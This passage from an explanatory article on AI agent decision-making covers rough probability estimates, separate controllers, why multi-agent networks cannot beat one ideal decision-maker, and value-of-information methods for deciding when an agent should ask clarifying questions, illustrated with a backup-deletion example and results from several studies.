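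Rough estimates can be as good as exact ones because, as with the backup, an error does no harm unless it moves the estimate across a threshold. Vatsa and Eiers give the example of failed software tests. A failure may come from a change that broke the code or from a random glitch. Ignoring a real fault wastes two hours of a developer's time, undoing a harmless change wastes one hour, and asking a person to look takes 15 minutes. The program should ignore the failure if the chance of a real fault is below 12.5%, undo the change if it is above 75%, and ask a person in between. If it estimates 80% when the true chance is 70%, it undoes the change and loses 18 minutes on average, instead of the 15 it takes to ask.

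They also prove an upper limit on the loss from a wrong probability. With two possible states, the loss is at most the size of the error times the largest difference between any two actions in how steeply their expected utilities change with the probability. In the file example that difference is 510 points, so an agent that reports 99.5% when the truth is 95% can lose at most 0.045 × 510 = 22.95 points. It actually loses 21.5. A controller can do little about such errors when the stakes are high.

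### When a separate controller helps in practice

Vatsa and Eiers also tested controllers on more realistic tasks, with mixed results. In a customer support test, an agent helps people fix their phones by asking them to check one setting after another. Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, solved 31 of 114 cases alone. It solved 69 when the prompt included the controller's list of checks, and 99 when the prompt also included every message the controller would send. In the last setup, the controller carried out the plan itself and left only unexpected turns to the model. Together they solved 102.

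The calculated order of the checks contributed little, since a controller that used a random order still solved 97 cases. Qwen's main fault was passing customers to a human before trying every check, and the controller prevented that. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 111 cases alone and 113 with the controller, so the main benefit for a stronger model was far fewer calls.

Ordering stock for a shop is closer to a fixed-information problem, because news about demand and deliveries arrives on its own and the agent decides only how much to order. On 60 such problems, a controller with no language model scored 0.598, while Opus 5.5 scored 0.560 using the best published strategy. Vatsa and Eiers saw results from the same benchmark while developing the controller, which may have raised its score.

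In the failed-test task, the controller had no advantage on the 169 real cases with complete data. It cost $14.16 per failure, compared with $13.23 both for Qwen, when given the same probabilities and prices, and for a simple rule that reran each test once and then asked a person. The controller did better when the researchers simulated the missing data, but they don't count this as evidence because simulations can favour a controller. GPT-5.6 Sol chose almost perfectly in Chu and Huang's tests when it had all the numbers. As models improve, the controller's benefit may come less from better arithmetic and more from lower cost, clearer logs and rules that the model cannot skip. Sun also expects some of the gaps to narrow.

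### No network of agents beats one ideal decision-maker

Another common way to improve decisions is to add more agents, such as a planner, a critic and a reviewer. *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) proves that, unless the extra agents bring in new evidence from outside, no network of them can do better on average than one ideal decision-maker who sees everything the network sees.

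The proof is short. Let E be all the evidence that enters the system, and let the true state be whether a backup exists.

1. Each agent works out its message from the evidence, the messages it has received and perhaps some randomness, such as the random choice of words in a model's output. The randomness carries no information about the backup.
2. The final action therefore depends only on E and on chance. Once E is fixed, the network is equally likely to delete the folder whether or not a backup exists.
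3. Given E, the network's expected utility is an average of the expected utilities of the possible actions, weighted by how often it takes each one. An average cannot exceed the highest value, which the ideal decision-maker always gets.
4. This holds for every possible E, so it also holds on average over all of them.

The proof assumes that messages never travel in a circle. A debate with a fixed number of rounds still meets this assumption, because one can treat each turn as a separate agent. The limit also applies to votes, critics and repeated self-checks.

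In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) reach a similar conclusion from the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. If agents pass on messages M derived from a context C, M cannot contain more information about the correct answer than C.

Outside evidence can raise the limit. This includes a database lookup, the result of running some code, or a reply from a person who has information the agents lack. A second language model with different training may also count, because it can provide facts that the first one can't, but a second copy of the same model rereading the same log doesn't count.

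The same limit applies to a controller. Because it adds no evidence, it can at most close the gap between the model's choices and the best choices possible with the same evidence. In the coding simulation, replacing the model's choices with the program's saved two or three minutes per task. Knowing the hidden facts would have saved another 11 minutes, but no available action revealed them.

### What a message can lose

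A network does worse than the ideal when its messages leave out information that matters to the decision. Suppose one agent reads the logs and another decides what to do with the folder. The logs support a 95% chance of a backup in half of the cases and a 99.9% chance in the other half. If the first agent reports "probably backed up" in both, the second can only assume the average, 97.45%.

| What the deciding agent knows | EU(delete) | EU(archive) | Value of the best action |
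|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | −15.5 | 6 | 6 |
| 99.9% | 9.49 | 6 | 9.49 |
| "Probably backed up" (97.45%) | −3.005 | 6 | 6 |

The agent archives in the first case and deletes in the second when it has the exact figures, for an average value of (6 + 9.49)/2 = 7.745. It always archives when it has only the vague message, and gets 6, so the vague wording lowers the average value by 1.745 points per folder.

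In general, the loss is the average of V(b) under the full evidence minus its average under the message. Ao and colleagues give an exact formula for the case in which the final step is to report a probability and a proper scoring rule grades it, meaning a rule under which honest reports score best on average. For the Brier score, which adds up squared errors, the loss is

average of Σ (b_E(s) − b_M(s))², summed over the states

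where b_E is the belief based on the full evidence and b_M the belief based on the message. For log loss, it is the information about the true state that the evidence contains and the message lacks. If a message passes through several agents, these information losses add up.

Ao and colleagues recommend measuring communication by how far it distorts beliefs, but this measure can be misleading for a particular decision. In the file example, the Brier loss is 2 × 0.0245², or about 0.0012, yet the agent loses over a fifth of the value. If the first agent merged cases of 50% and 90%, the Brier loss would be 0.08, about 67 times as large, but no value would be lost, because archiving is best in both cases. The message needs to be precise near the threshold of 99.2%. Passing on the probability itself is safest, since the deciding agent may have different utilities.

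Yamin and colleagues' heart disease tests showed that a controller given only a model's reported probability is in the same position as the second agent.

Ao and colleagues also ran relays of agents on 200 multiple-choice questions. GPT-4.1 mini answered 90.7% correctly alone, 41.2% in a relay of two and 22.5% in a relay of five, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. These relays were unusually harsh because the first agent had to analyse the question without answering it, and the later agents never saw the question. The results show how much a bad handover can reduce accuracy, but many real systems give every agent the original request.

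On 50 of the questions, relays of three agents scored 75.2% when they passed on probabilities for the four answers and 58.1% when they passed on prose. The prompt for the probabilities asked for only the four numbers, with no room to reason first, so passing on probabilities may work better than this result suggests.

Access to outside information helped only when the model did not already know that information. With Wikipedia, GPT-4.1 mini got 87.2% of the ordinary questions right, slightly fewer than without it. On questions about invented people and things, which the model could not have known about, a lookup tool raised its score from 24.3% to 82.7%.

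Under the theory, human review is evaluated by its expected loss, like any other action. A long argument among the agents therefore doesn't justify a review if the evidence supports a low-risk action.

### Thinking longer about the same evidence

The limit is based on comparing a network with an ideal decision-maker, who immediately draws every correct conclusion from the evidence. A language model doesn't do this, so more computation can improve its decisions even without new evidence.

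Suppose one page of the logs records that last night's backup succeeded, and a page much later shows that the backup skips this folder. An agent that reads quickly might notice only the first entry and put the chance that the folder is backed up at 99.5%. If it read more slowly, it would find both entries and put the chance close to zero, which is a much better estimate from the same evidence. DeLLMa's gains from sampling more states also come from making better use of the same evidence.

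Tran and Kiela compared a single agent with a team that split each question into steps, using questions that require combining several facts and giving both the same total budget for reasoning. With 100 tokens, too little for any useful reasoning, the team answered 36.4% correctly and the single agent 29.0%, on average across four models and two sets of questions. With 500 tokens, the single agent was slightly ahead, at 39.0% to the team's 37.6%. Studies that find an advantage for teams often let them use more computation in total.

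A team can also help if one model makes poor use of a long or confusing context. The theorem guarantees that the messages contain no more information than the full context, but a model may in effect use only part of that context, and good messages can contain more than that part. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) stresses that the theorem assumes perfect use of the context. It reports that when Tran and Kiela heavily damaged the context by hiding or replacing words, the team outperformed the single model, which had previously been ahead. It also describes a system that solved a million-step puzzle by giving each step to fresh agents, who saw only what that step required and voted on the move. The error rate per step stayed the same as the puzzle grew.

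More computation cannot take a system past the limit, however. If one in twenty folders with logs like these has no backup, and nothing in the logs distinguishes those folders from the rest, then the right estimate of the probability that this folder has a backup is 95%, however long the model thinks. A model that raises its estimate from 95% to 99.9% without finding anything new in the logs has become less accurate, and it will now delete the folder. Agreement among five copies of the model would not justify deleting it either. The agent would need new evidence, such as a reply from the backup server.

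## Gathering information before committing

Suppose the agent can reach the backup server after all. Checking for a backup takes a few minutes, and the user counts the delay as a loss of 1 point. Whether to check is also a decision under uncertainty, and the agent can make it with the numbers it already has.

### What an answer is worth

The value of information is the expected gain in utility from learning something before choosing. To find it, the agent goes through the possible answers to a question. For each answer y, it works out the belief b_y it would then hold and the value V(b_y) of the best action under that belief. It averages these values, weighted by the probability of each answer, and subtracts the value of acting now:

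VoI = Σ P(y) × V(b_y) − V(b), summed over the possible answers

The agent should ask only if this is more than asking costs.

Suppose the check is always correct. If the agent is 95% confident that a backup exists, it has a 95% chance of finding one, deleting the folder and earning 10, and a 5% chance of finding none, archiving the folder and earning 6. Checking first therefore earns an average of 9.5 + 0.3 = 9.8. Archiving without checking earns 6, so the check is worth 3.8 and the agent should make it. At 99.9% confidence, checking first earns an average of 9.996, while deleting at once earns an average of 9.49. The check is then worth only 0.506, so the agent should delete the folder without checking.

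| Confidence in the backup | Uncertainty removed (bits) | Value of the check | Best course if the check costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.8 | Archive |
| 50% | 1.00 | 2.0 | Check |
| 95% | 0.29 | 3.8 | Check |
| 99.2% | 0.07 | 3.97 | Check |
| 99.9% | 0.01 | 0.506 | Delete |

Some methods choose the question expected to remove the most uncertainty. They would rate the check highest at 50%, where the uncertainty is one bit, the same as for a fair coin toss. But the check is worth nearly twice as much at 99.2%, where little uncertainty remains and the choice between deleting and archiving is closest.

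An answer can also reduce uncertainty but be worth nothing because it doesn't change the decision. Suppose the server is down, but a colleague remembers which folders have backups and is right 80% of the time. If the colleague says yes, the odds of a backup rise from 19 to 1 to 76 to 1. Deleting needs odds of more than 126.5 to 1, so the agent archives either way. A colleague who is right 90% of the time can change the decision, but the answer is worth only 0.89 points, so asking isn't worthwhile if it takes a point's worth of someone's time.

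*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) compared methods that aim to reduce uncertainty with a method that uses the value of information. On ambiguous factual questions with GPT-5.4-mini, the answers were of nearly the same quality, but the methods that aimed to reduce uncertainty asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many clarifying questions.

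Every V in the formula is the value of a choice from fixed information. To evaluate five yes-or-no questions, an agent has to solve the fixed-information problem eleven times, once for its current belief and once for each of the ten possible answers. If it handles that problem badly, it will also ask the wrong questions.

### When free information cannot hurt

Good's result of 1967, that an ideal agent never loses by looking at free evidence, follows from the same formula. An agent that doesn't ask must take one action whatever the answer would have been. An agent that asks can choose a different action for each answer, or the same one every time if that is best. In symbols,

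Σ P(y) × max EU(a | y) ≥ max Σ P(y) × EU(a | y)

where each maximum is over the actions. The left side is the value of asking first, and the right side is V(b). They are equal only if one action is best whatever the answer, as with the colleague who is right 80% of the time.

*Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the argument back to the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson in 1931 and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey. Good was trying to explain why people should prefer a probability based on more evidence. He pointed out that looking something up in one's own records also counts as an observation. An agent with fixed information therefore has a reason to reread its logs before an irreversible step, as long as doing so takes almost no time or compute.

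*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists the conditions for this result. The states must not depend on what the agent does. In the file example, they would if contacting the backup server started a synchronisation that overwrote the old backup. The agent must also be dynamically consistent, meaning that it will later choose as it now plans to, and its probabilities must add up to one, even over infinitely many states. The result can also fail because of how other people react, as the economist Jack Hirshleifer showed in 1971. For example, a website might raise the price of a flight because an agent keeps looking it up.

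Philosophers disagree about when the result holds. Graves, in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extends it to uncertain evidence, which is what an agent usually gets from reading someone's message. Bradley and Steele, in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that it fails for agents with imprecise beliefs, such as "somewhere between 90% and 99.9%", under the plausible decision rules for such beliefs. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, argue that looking first is rational only when it makes the agent's action depend on the answer to a question.

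Language models are most likely to fail a simpler condition, which is that an agent's possible future beliefs must average out to its present belief. An ideal agent meets this condition because it cannot expect in advance to become more confident. A model that estimates each belief separately may not. Suppose it is 95% confident in the backup and considers asking whether the folder's name is in capital letters. If its confidence would be 99.5% after either answer, the formula gives the question a value of 7.45 − 6 = 1.45. The agent would ask this useless question and then delete the folder, although the evidence still supports only 95% confidence. In the medical tests by Yamin and colleagues, models' reported probabilities often broke this averaging rule.

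### Calculating whether to ask

The agent that Dong and colleagues built applies the formula with a language model supplying the numbers:

1. The model gives a probability to each candidate for the truth, such as each disease a patient might have.
2. It writes a few questions that have a fixed set of answers.
3. It predicts how the user would answer if each candidate were true. Together with the belief, these predictions give the probability of each answer.
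4. It adds each imagined answer to the conversation and estimates the belief again, which gives V(b_y).
5. If the best question is worth more than it costs, the agent asks it and starts again. Otherwise, it takes the Bayes action.

Dong and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both now old. The agent had four tasks: identify one of 100 animals for 1 point, diagnose one of 15 diseases for 10 points, predict which of three flights a user would prefer, and shop for a product from a request with details removed. They compared the method with never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, telling the model to ask when unsure, and asking until the model's stated confidence reached a threshold.

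A fixed confidence threshold can make an agent stop asking questions too early or too late. An agent with a 90% threshold stopped after asking a patient nine questions and gave the wrong diagnosis, while the value-of-information agent continued to the thirteenth question and got it right. In the animal game, the value-of-information agent stopped after eight questions with the correct answer. The threshold agent had the same answer by then but continued to a seventeenth question.

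Dong and colleagues report that their method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, but their detailed results are slightly less favourable. With a penalty of 0.01 per question, always asking up to the limit scored 14.40 on the two guessing tasks with GPT-4.1, while their method scored 14.14. With a penalty of 0.05, never asking scored 0.54 on the shopping task, while their method scored 0.52. These losses are narrow, and the researchers gave the alternatives an advantage by picking the best setting for each after seeing the scores.

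The method did worst when questions were expensive. These are Gemini's scores on the guessing tasks:

| Cost per question | Value of information | Best alternative | What the alternative did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 | Asked until 90% confident |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 | Asked until 90% confident |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 | Asked five questions |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 | Asked until 50% confident |
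| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 | Never asked |

Still, at a cost of 0.20 the next-best alternative scored −4.60, so the method did cut back on questions, but not by enough.

### Why it asked too much

With correct beliefs, the agent would do at least as well on average as an agent that never asks. It asks a question only if the expected value after the answer, minus the penalty for asking, is higher than the value of acting now. Each question therefore raises its expected score, which starts at V(b). A score of −0.96 could still come from bad luck, but it is more likely that the model overestimated the value of its questions.

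The animal game supports this. With 100 equally likely animals, a yes-or-no answer can at best double the chance of a correct guess, from 1% to 2%, so the first question is worth at most 0.01 points. (The model could also predict "maybe", which would raise the limit to 0.02.) Yet in the published example, the agent estimated the value of a question at 0.26 in the first round. It must have assigned some animal far too high a probability.

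The damage is visible even at a penalty of 0.05 points per question, where the method did well overall. Gemini asked an average of 4.2 questions per animal, which took 0.21 points off its score, and named the right animal only 15% of the time. It lost an average of 0.06 points per game, while an immediate guess would have earned 0.01. Its diagnoses, worth 10 points each, more than made up for this loss.

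The overestimates may also have helped, because the method looks only one question ahead. Seven well-chosen questions can identify any of 100 animals. If each question deducts 0.05, the total deduction is 0.35, well below the full point for a correct answer. But no early question improves the next guess enough to make up for its own deduction, so an agent with correct beliefs that looked one question ahead would have guessed at once. GPT-4.1 asked about 11 questions per game and earned 0.17, much better than an immediate guess. At 0.20 each, seven questions deduct 1.40, more than the animal is worth, so the overestimates had no error to correct. Correct beliefs would have prevented the losses, but to do well at 0.05 per question the agent would also have needed to plan several questions ahead.

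### Acting first and being corrected

Users can often correct an agent after it acts, so the agent can learn what they want by acting as well as by asking. REVOIR, a method from Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, accounts for this. It compares asking before acting with acting first and perhaps receiving a correction, and it subtracts a penalty for reading and writing each message.

In a test on ambiguous questions with a small Llama model, REVOIR asked fewer questions when the simulated user could correct it, and the total of questions and corrections also fell. The other methods asked more questions in that setting. Models that simply reasoned before responding rarely asked anything, and longer reasoning generally led to fewer questions. The extra reasoning seems to have gone into composing an answer instead of checking whether they had understood the question.

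The second test used household cooking tasks in which the user has hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues report that REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the preferences when its prompt included examples of other users. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% while asking about five times as many. REVOIR also scored about six points higher than an agent that asked at every opportunity. This is consistent with Good's result, which concerns what an ideal agent could do with the extra answers, because this agent may have used them badly. Like Dong and colleagues' method, REVOIR looks only one step ahead.

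### Telling the agent its own odds

An agent is less likely to overestimate a question's value if its probabilities come from a record of past results. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) estimates the probabilities separately and puts them in the prompt with the costs. The language model, rather than a controller, then decides whether to gather more information.

The researchers' first test is a puzzle with three boxes, one of which holds a prize. The agent can guess a box or open one to check, but each check multiplies the prize by a factor γ below 1. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, followed their target strategy in 94% of games when it knew each box's probability and could reason first. That fell to 20% when it knew the probabilities but could not reason. It followed the strategy in 23% of games without the probabilities, but no agent could be expected to play well without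 them.

The target strategy seems slightly wrong. Ding and colleagues state that the agent should guess if its best box has a probability above γ, and otherwise check that box. Suppose the probabilities are 50%, 30% and 20%, and γ is 0.55. Under this rule, the agent checks the first box. If that box is empty, the agent still has to guess between the other two or check again, so checking is worth only 0.55 × (0.5 + 0.3) = 0.44, while guessing at once is worth 0.50. The 94% shows that the model can apply a rule about probabilities and the penalty for checking, but not necessarily that it found the best rule.

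The second test is more realistic. The model answers 1,000 factual questions and can look up documents once for each, but doing so multiplies the reward for a correct answer by γ, a number below 1. It should look something up when γ times its chance of being right with the documents exceeds its chance of being right without them. The model's stated confidence was too inaccurate to guide this choice, with an average error of 62 percentage points. Ding and colleagues corrected it using the model's results on other questions, which reduced the error to 3 points.

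| Method | Looked up | Correct | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never look up | 0% | 22.6% | 0.226 |
| Always look up | 100% | 57.8% | 0.213 |
| Model decides | 61.4% | 50.1% | 0.283 |
| Model decides with corrected odds | 65.3% | 51.2% | 0.293 |

Such a large improvement in calibration raised the reward by only 0.01, probably because the plain model already made many of these decisions correctly.

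In the third test, the agent has to read a data file without knowing its format. It can test one feature of the format at a time or run its code and see whether it works. A small program estimates the probabilities of the possible formats from the file's name. Reinforcement learning raised the average reward to 0.259, or 0.268 when the model was also given these probabilities. The model trained with the probabilities adjusted to the penalties for each action, while the one trained without them always tested the format before running any code, even when running the code would have revealed the format at a smaller penalty.

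### Which missing facts change the plan

All these methods depend on the agent thinking of the right question. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests this ability with Ask2Decide, a benchmark of 43 planning tasks such as routing vehicles and assigning nurses. The agent gets a request and incomplete records. A person, or a model playing one, knows several facts missing from the records and answers questions about specific vehicles, workers or other items.

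In one task, the agent plans rides for two vehicles whose return deadlines are missing from the records. Vehicle 1 must return by 10:00 today, which rules out the plan that would otherwise be best. Vehicle 2 must return by 10:40, but the best plan already gets it back in time. The two deadlines sound equally important, but only the first is worth asking about because it changes which plan the agent should choose.

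For each missing fact, a solver (a program that finds the best plan) calculates how much it matters. It looks for the plan that is safest if the agent doesn't know whether the fact is true:

regret of a fact = min over plans of max(loss if the fact is false, loss if it is true)

This regret is a worst-case measure that uses no probabilities. In the file example, the safest plan is archiving, which loses at most 4 points compared with the best action. The regret is therefore 4 at any level of confidence, while the value of a perfect check falls from 3.8 at 95% confidence to 0.506 at 99.9%. The regret is an upper limit on the value of information, so a fact with zero regret is never worth asking about. A fact with high regret may not be worth asking about either if it is very unlikely.

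A fact can also lower the best possible outcome without being worth asking about. In a task about blending candy, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but leaves the best recipe the same, so not knowing the price causes zero regret. The value of one fact can also depend on others. In the vehicle task, a 25-minute limit on rides makes no difference by itself but changes the best plan once the agent knows the other missing facts, so an agent that judges its questions one at a time could overlook it.

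The table shows the first plan each model submitted. A loss of 0 means the plan was the best possible, and a loss of 1 means it was impossible to carry out or at least twice as costly as the best plan.

| Model | Questions asked | Impossible plans | Average loss | Average loss when given every fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 0.80 | 0.06 |
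| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.17 |

GPT-6.1 Sol planned almost perfectly when it had complete information, so nearly all its loss came from facts it had not uncovered. Models could ask questions without penalty up to a limit of 15 replies, but on average every model stopped well before the limit. The three models that regularly asked questions uncovered 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of similar facts that didn't. On the largest tasks, they showed no clear preference for the useful facts.

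This is nearly the opposite of the needless questions and tests in the October benchmarks. In those benchmarks, the prompt listed the possibilities or the missing information, whereas in Ask2Decide the agent has to suspect that the records are wrong. The rules make this harder than it might be in an office, because the person won't answer "Is there anything else I should know?"

Tang and colleagues also had 19 people play the person with the missing facts. When a plan was wrong, 43% of their replies rejected it without giving the fact that would correct it, compared with 7% of replies from an ordinary simulated user. The tests of REVOIR also relied mainly on simulated users, so the method may do less well with real ones, especially where it depends on their corrections.

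### Training models to ask

Another approach is to train a model to ask questions, rather than calculate the value of each one. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) does this with CIGAsk, which rewards a small model for a correct final answer and for questions whose replies make the correct answer more likely, according to a fixed copy of the model. It also adds 0.3 to the reward when the model asks about an ambiguous request, and subtracts 0.3 when the model fails to ask about one or asks about a clear one.

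In one example, the user asks for a company's operating loss carryforward, and the table gives figures for both 2018 and 2019. A prompted model asks for "more context" and learns nothing, while the trained model asks which period the user means.

On a set of questions about financial tables, the version with 7 billion parameters responded with a clarifying question to about 87% of the ambiguous requests and 26% of the clear ones. Only about 16% of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous, so at these rates roughly three in five of its clarifying questions were unnecessary. Without the reward for asking at the right time, it responded with a clarifying question to only about 17% of the ambiguous requests.

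CIGAsk needs training data with ambiguous requests already labelled. Its rewards also penalise every needless question equally, whatever the stakes, so it would need retraining for more serious decisions.

### Talking a decision through

*Decision-Oriented Dialogue for Human-AI Collaboration* (Lin, Tomlin and colleagues, 2023) studies three tasks in which an assistant and a user exchange information to reach a decision: matching reviewers to papers, planning a day in a city, and finding flights for two people who want to arrive at about the same time. In the city task, the assistant knows the prices and locations, and the user knows what they like. The goal is to maximise the value of the final plan minus a penalty for the messages. Dong and colleagues, who grouped this work with static methods, score their own agent the same way.

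Pairs of people achieved about 90% of the best possible score on the first two tasks and close to 100% on the third. GPT-3, the model tested as an assistant, had longer conversations with people and got worse results. It tended to ask general questions, such as whether the user had any other preferences, which did little to narrow the options.

In one variation that did test a choice from fixed information, Lin and colleagues gave the model an entire conversation between two people, except for the final proposal, and had it make the proposal. In the city task, it did better than when it had seen only part of the conversation, but much worse than the people. It had all the information the people had exchanged but could not work out the best plan from it. GPT-6.1 Sol's results with complete information suggest that current models have largely overcome this weakness, at least when they use a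 solver.

### When to ask and when to act

Reversibility can matter more than confidence. The next table keeps the agent 95% confident in the backup and changes only what happens if it deletes the folder and there is none:

| If there is no backup | Utility of deleting | Best action now | Value of acting now | Value of a perfect check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The files are gone for good | −500 | Archive | 6 | 3.8 |
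| Someone can recreate them with effort | −50 | Delete | 7 | 2.8 |
| The user can easily undo the deletion | −10 | Delete | 9 | 0.8 |

If a check costs 1, the agent should make it in the first two cases and delete the folder without checking in the third. If it costs 5, the agent should never check, because the check cannot be worth more than 4.

Increasing the possible loss further doesn't make the perfect check more valuable, since the agent can always archive, but it does make an unreliable answer less valuable. An answer from the colleague who is right 90% of the time is worth 0.89 points when the loss is 500. It is worth nothing when the loss is 5,000, because the agent would then archive whatever the colleague said.

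A late answer can still be useful if the agent takes a reversible step in the meantime. It can archive the folder tonight, ask the user in the morning whether there is a backup, and delete the archived copy if there is. The agent can also ask about the user's preferences in advance, for example to create a preference profile like the one GUIDE builds.

Calculating the value of each question makes most sense when the stakes and costs vary between cases and there are past results to check the probabilities against. When the agent can't act until it has every missing detail, as in the calendar experiment, a rule to ask for them all at once is simpler and works as well. Training suits many similar, low-stakes requests. In planning tasks, an agent with a solver can test plausible changes to the records, such as an earlier return time for each vehicle, and ask first about those that would change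 its plan.
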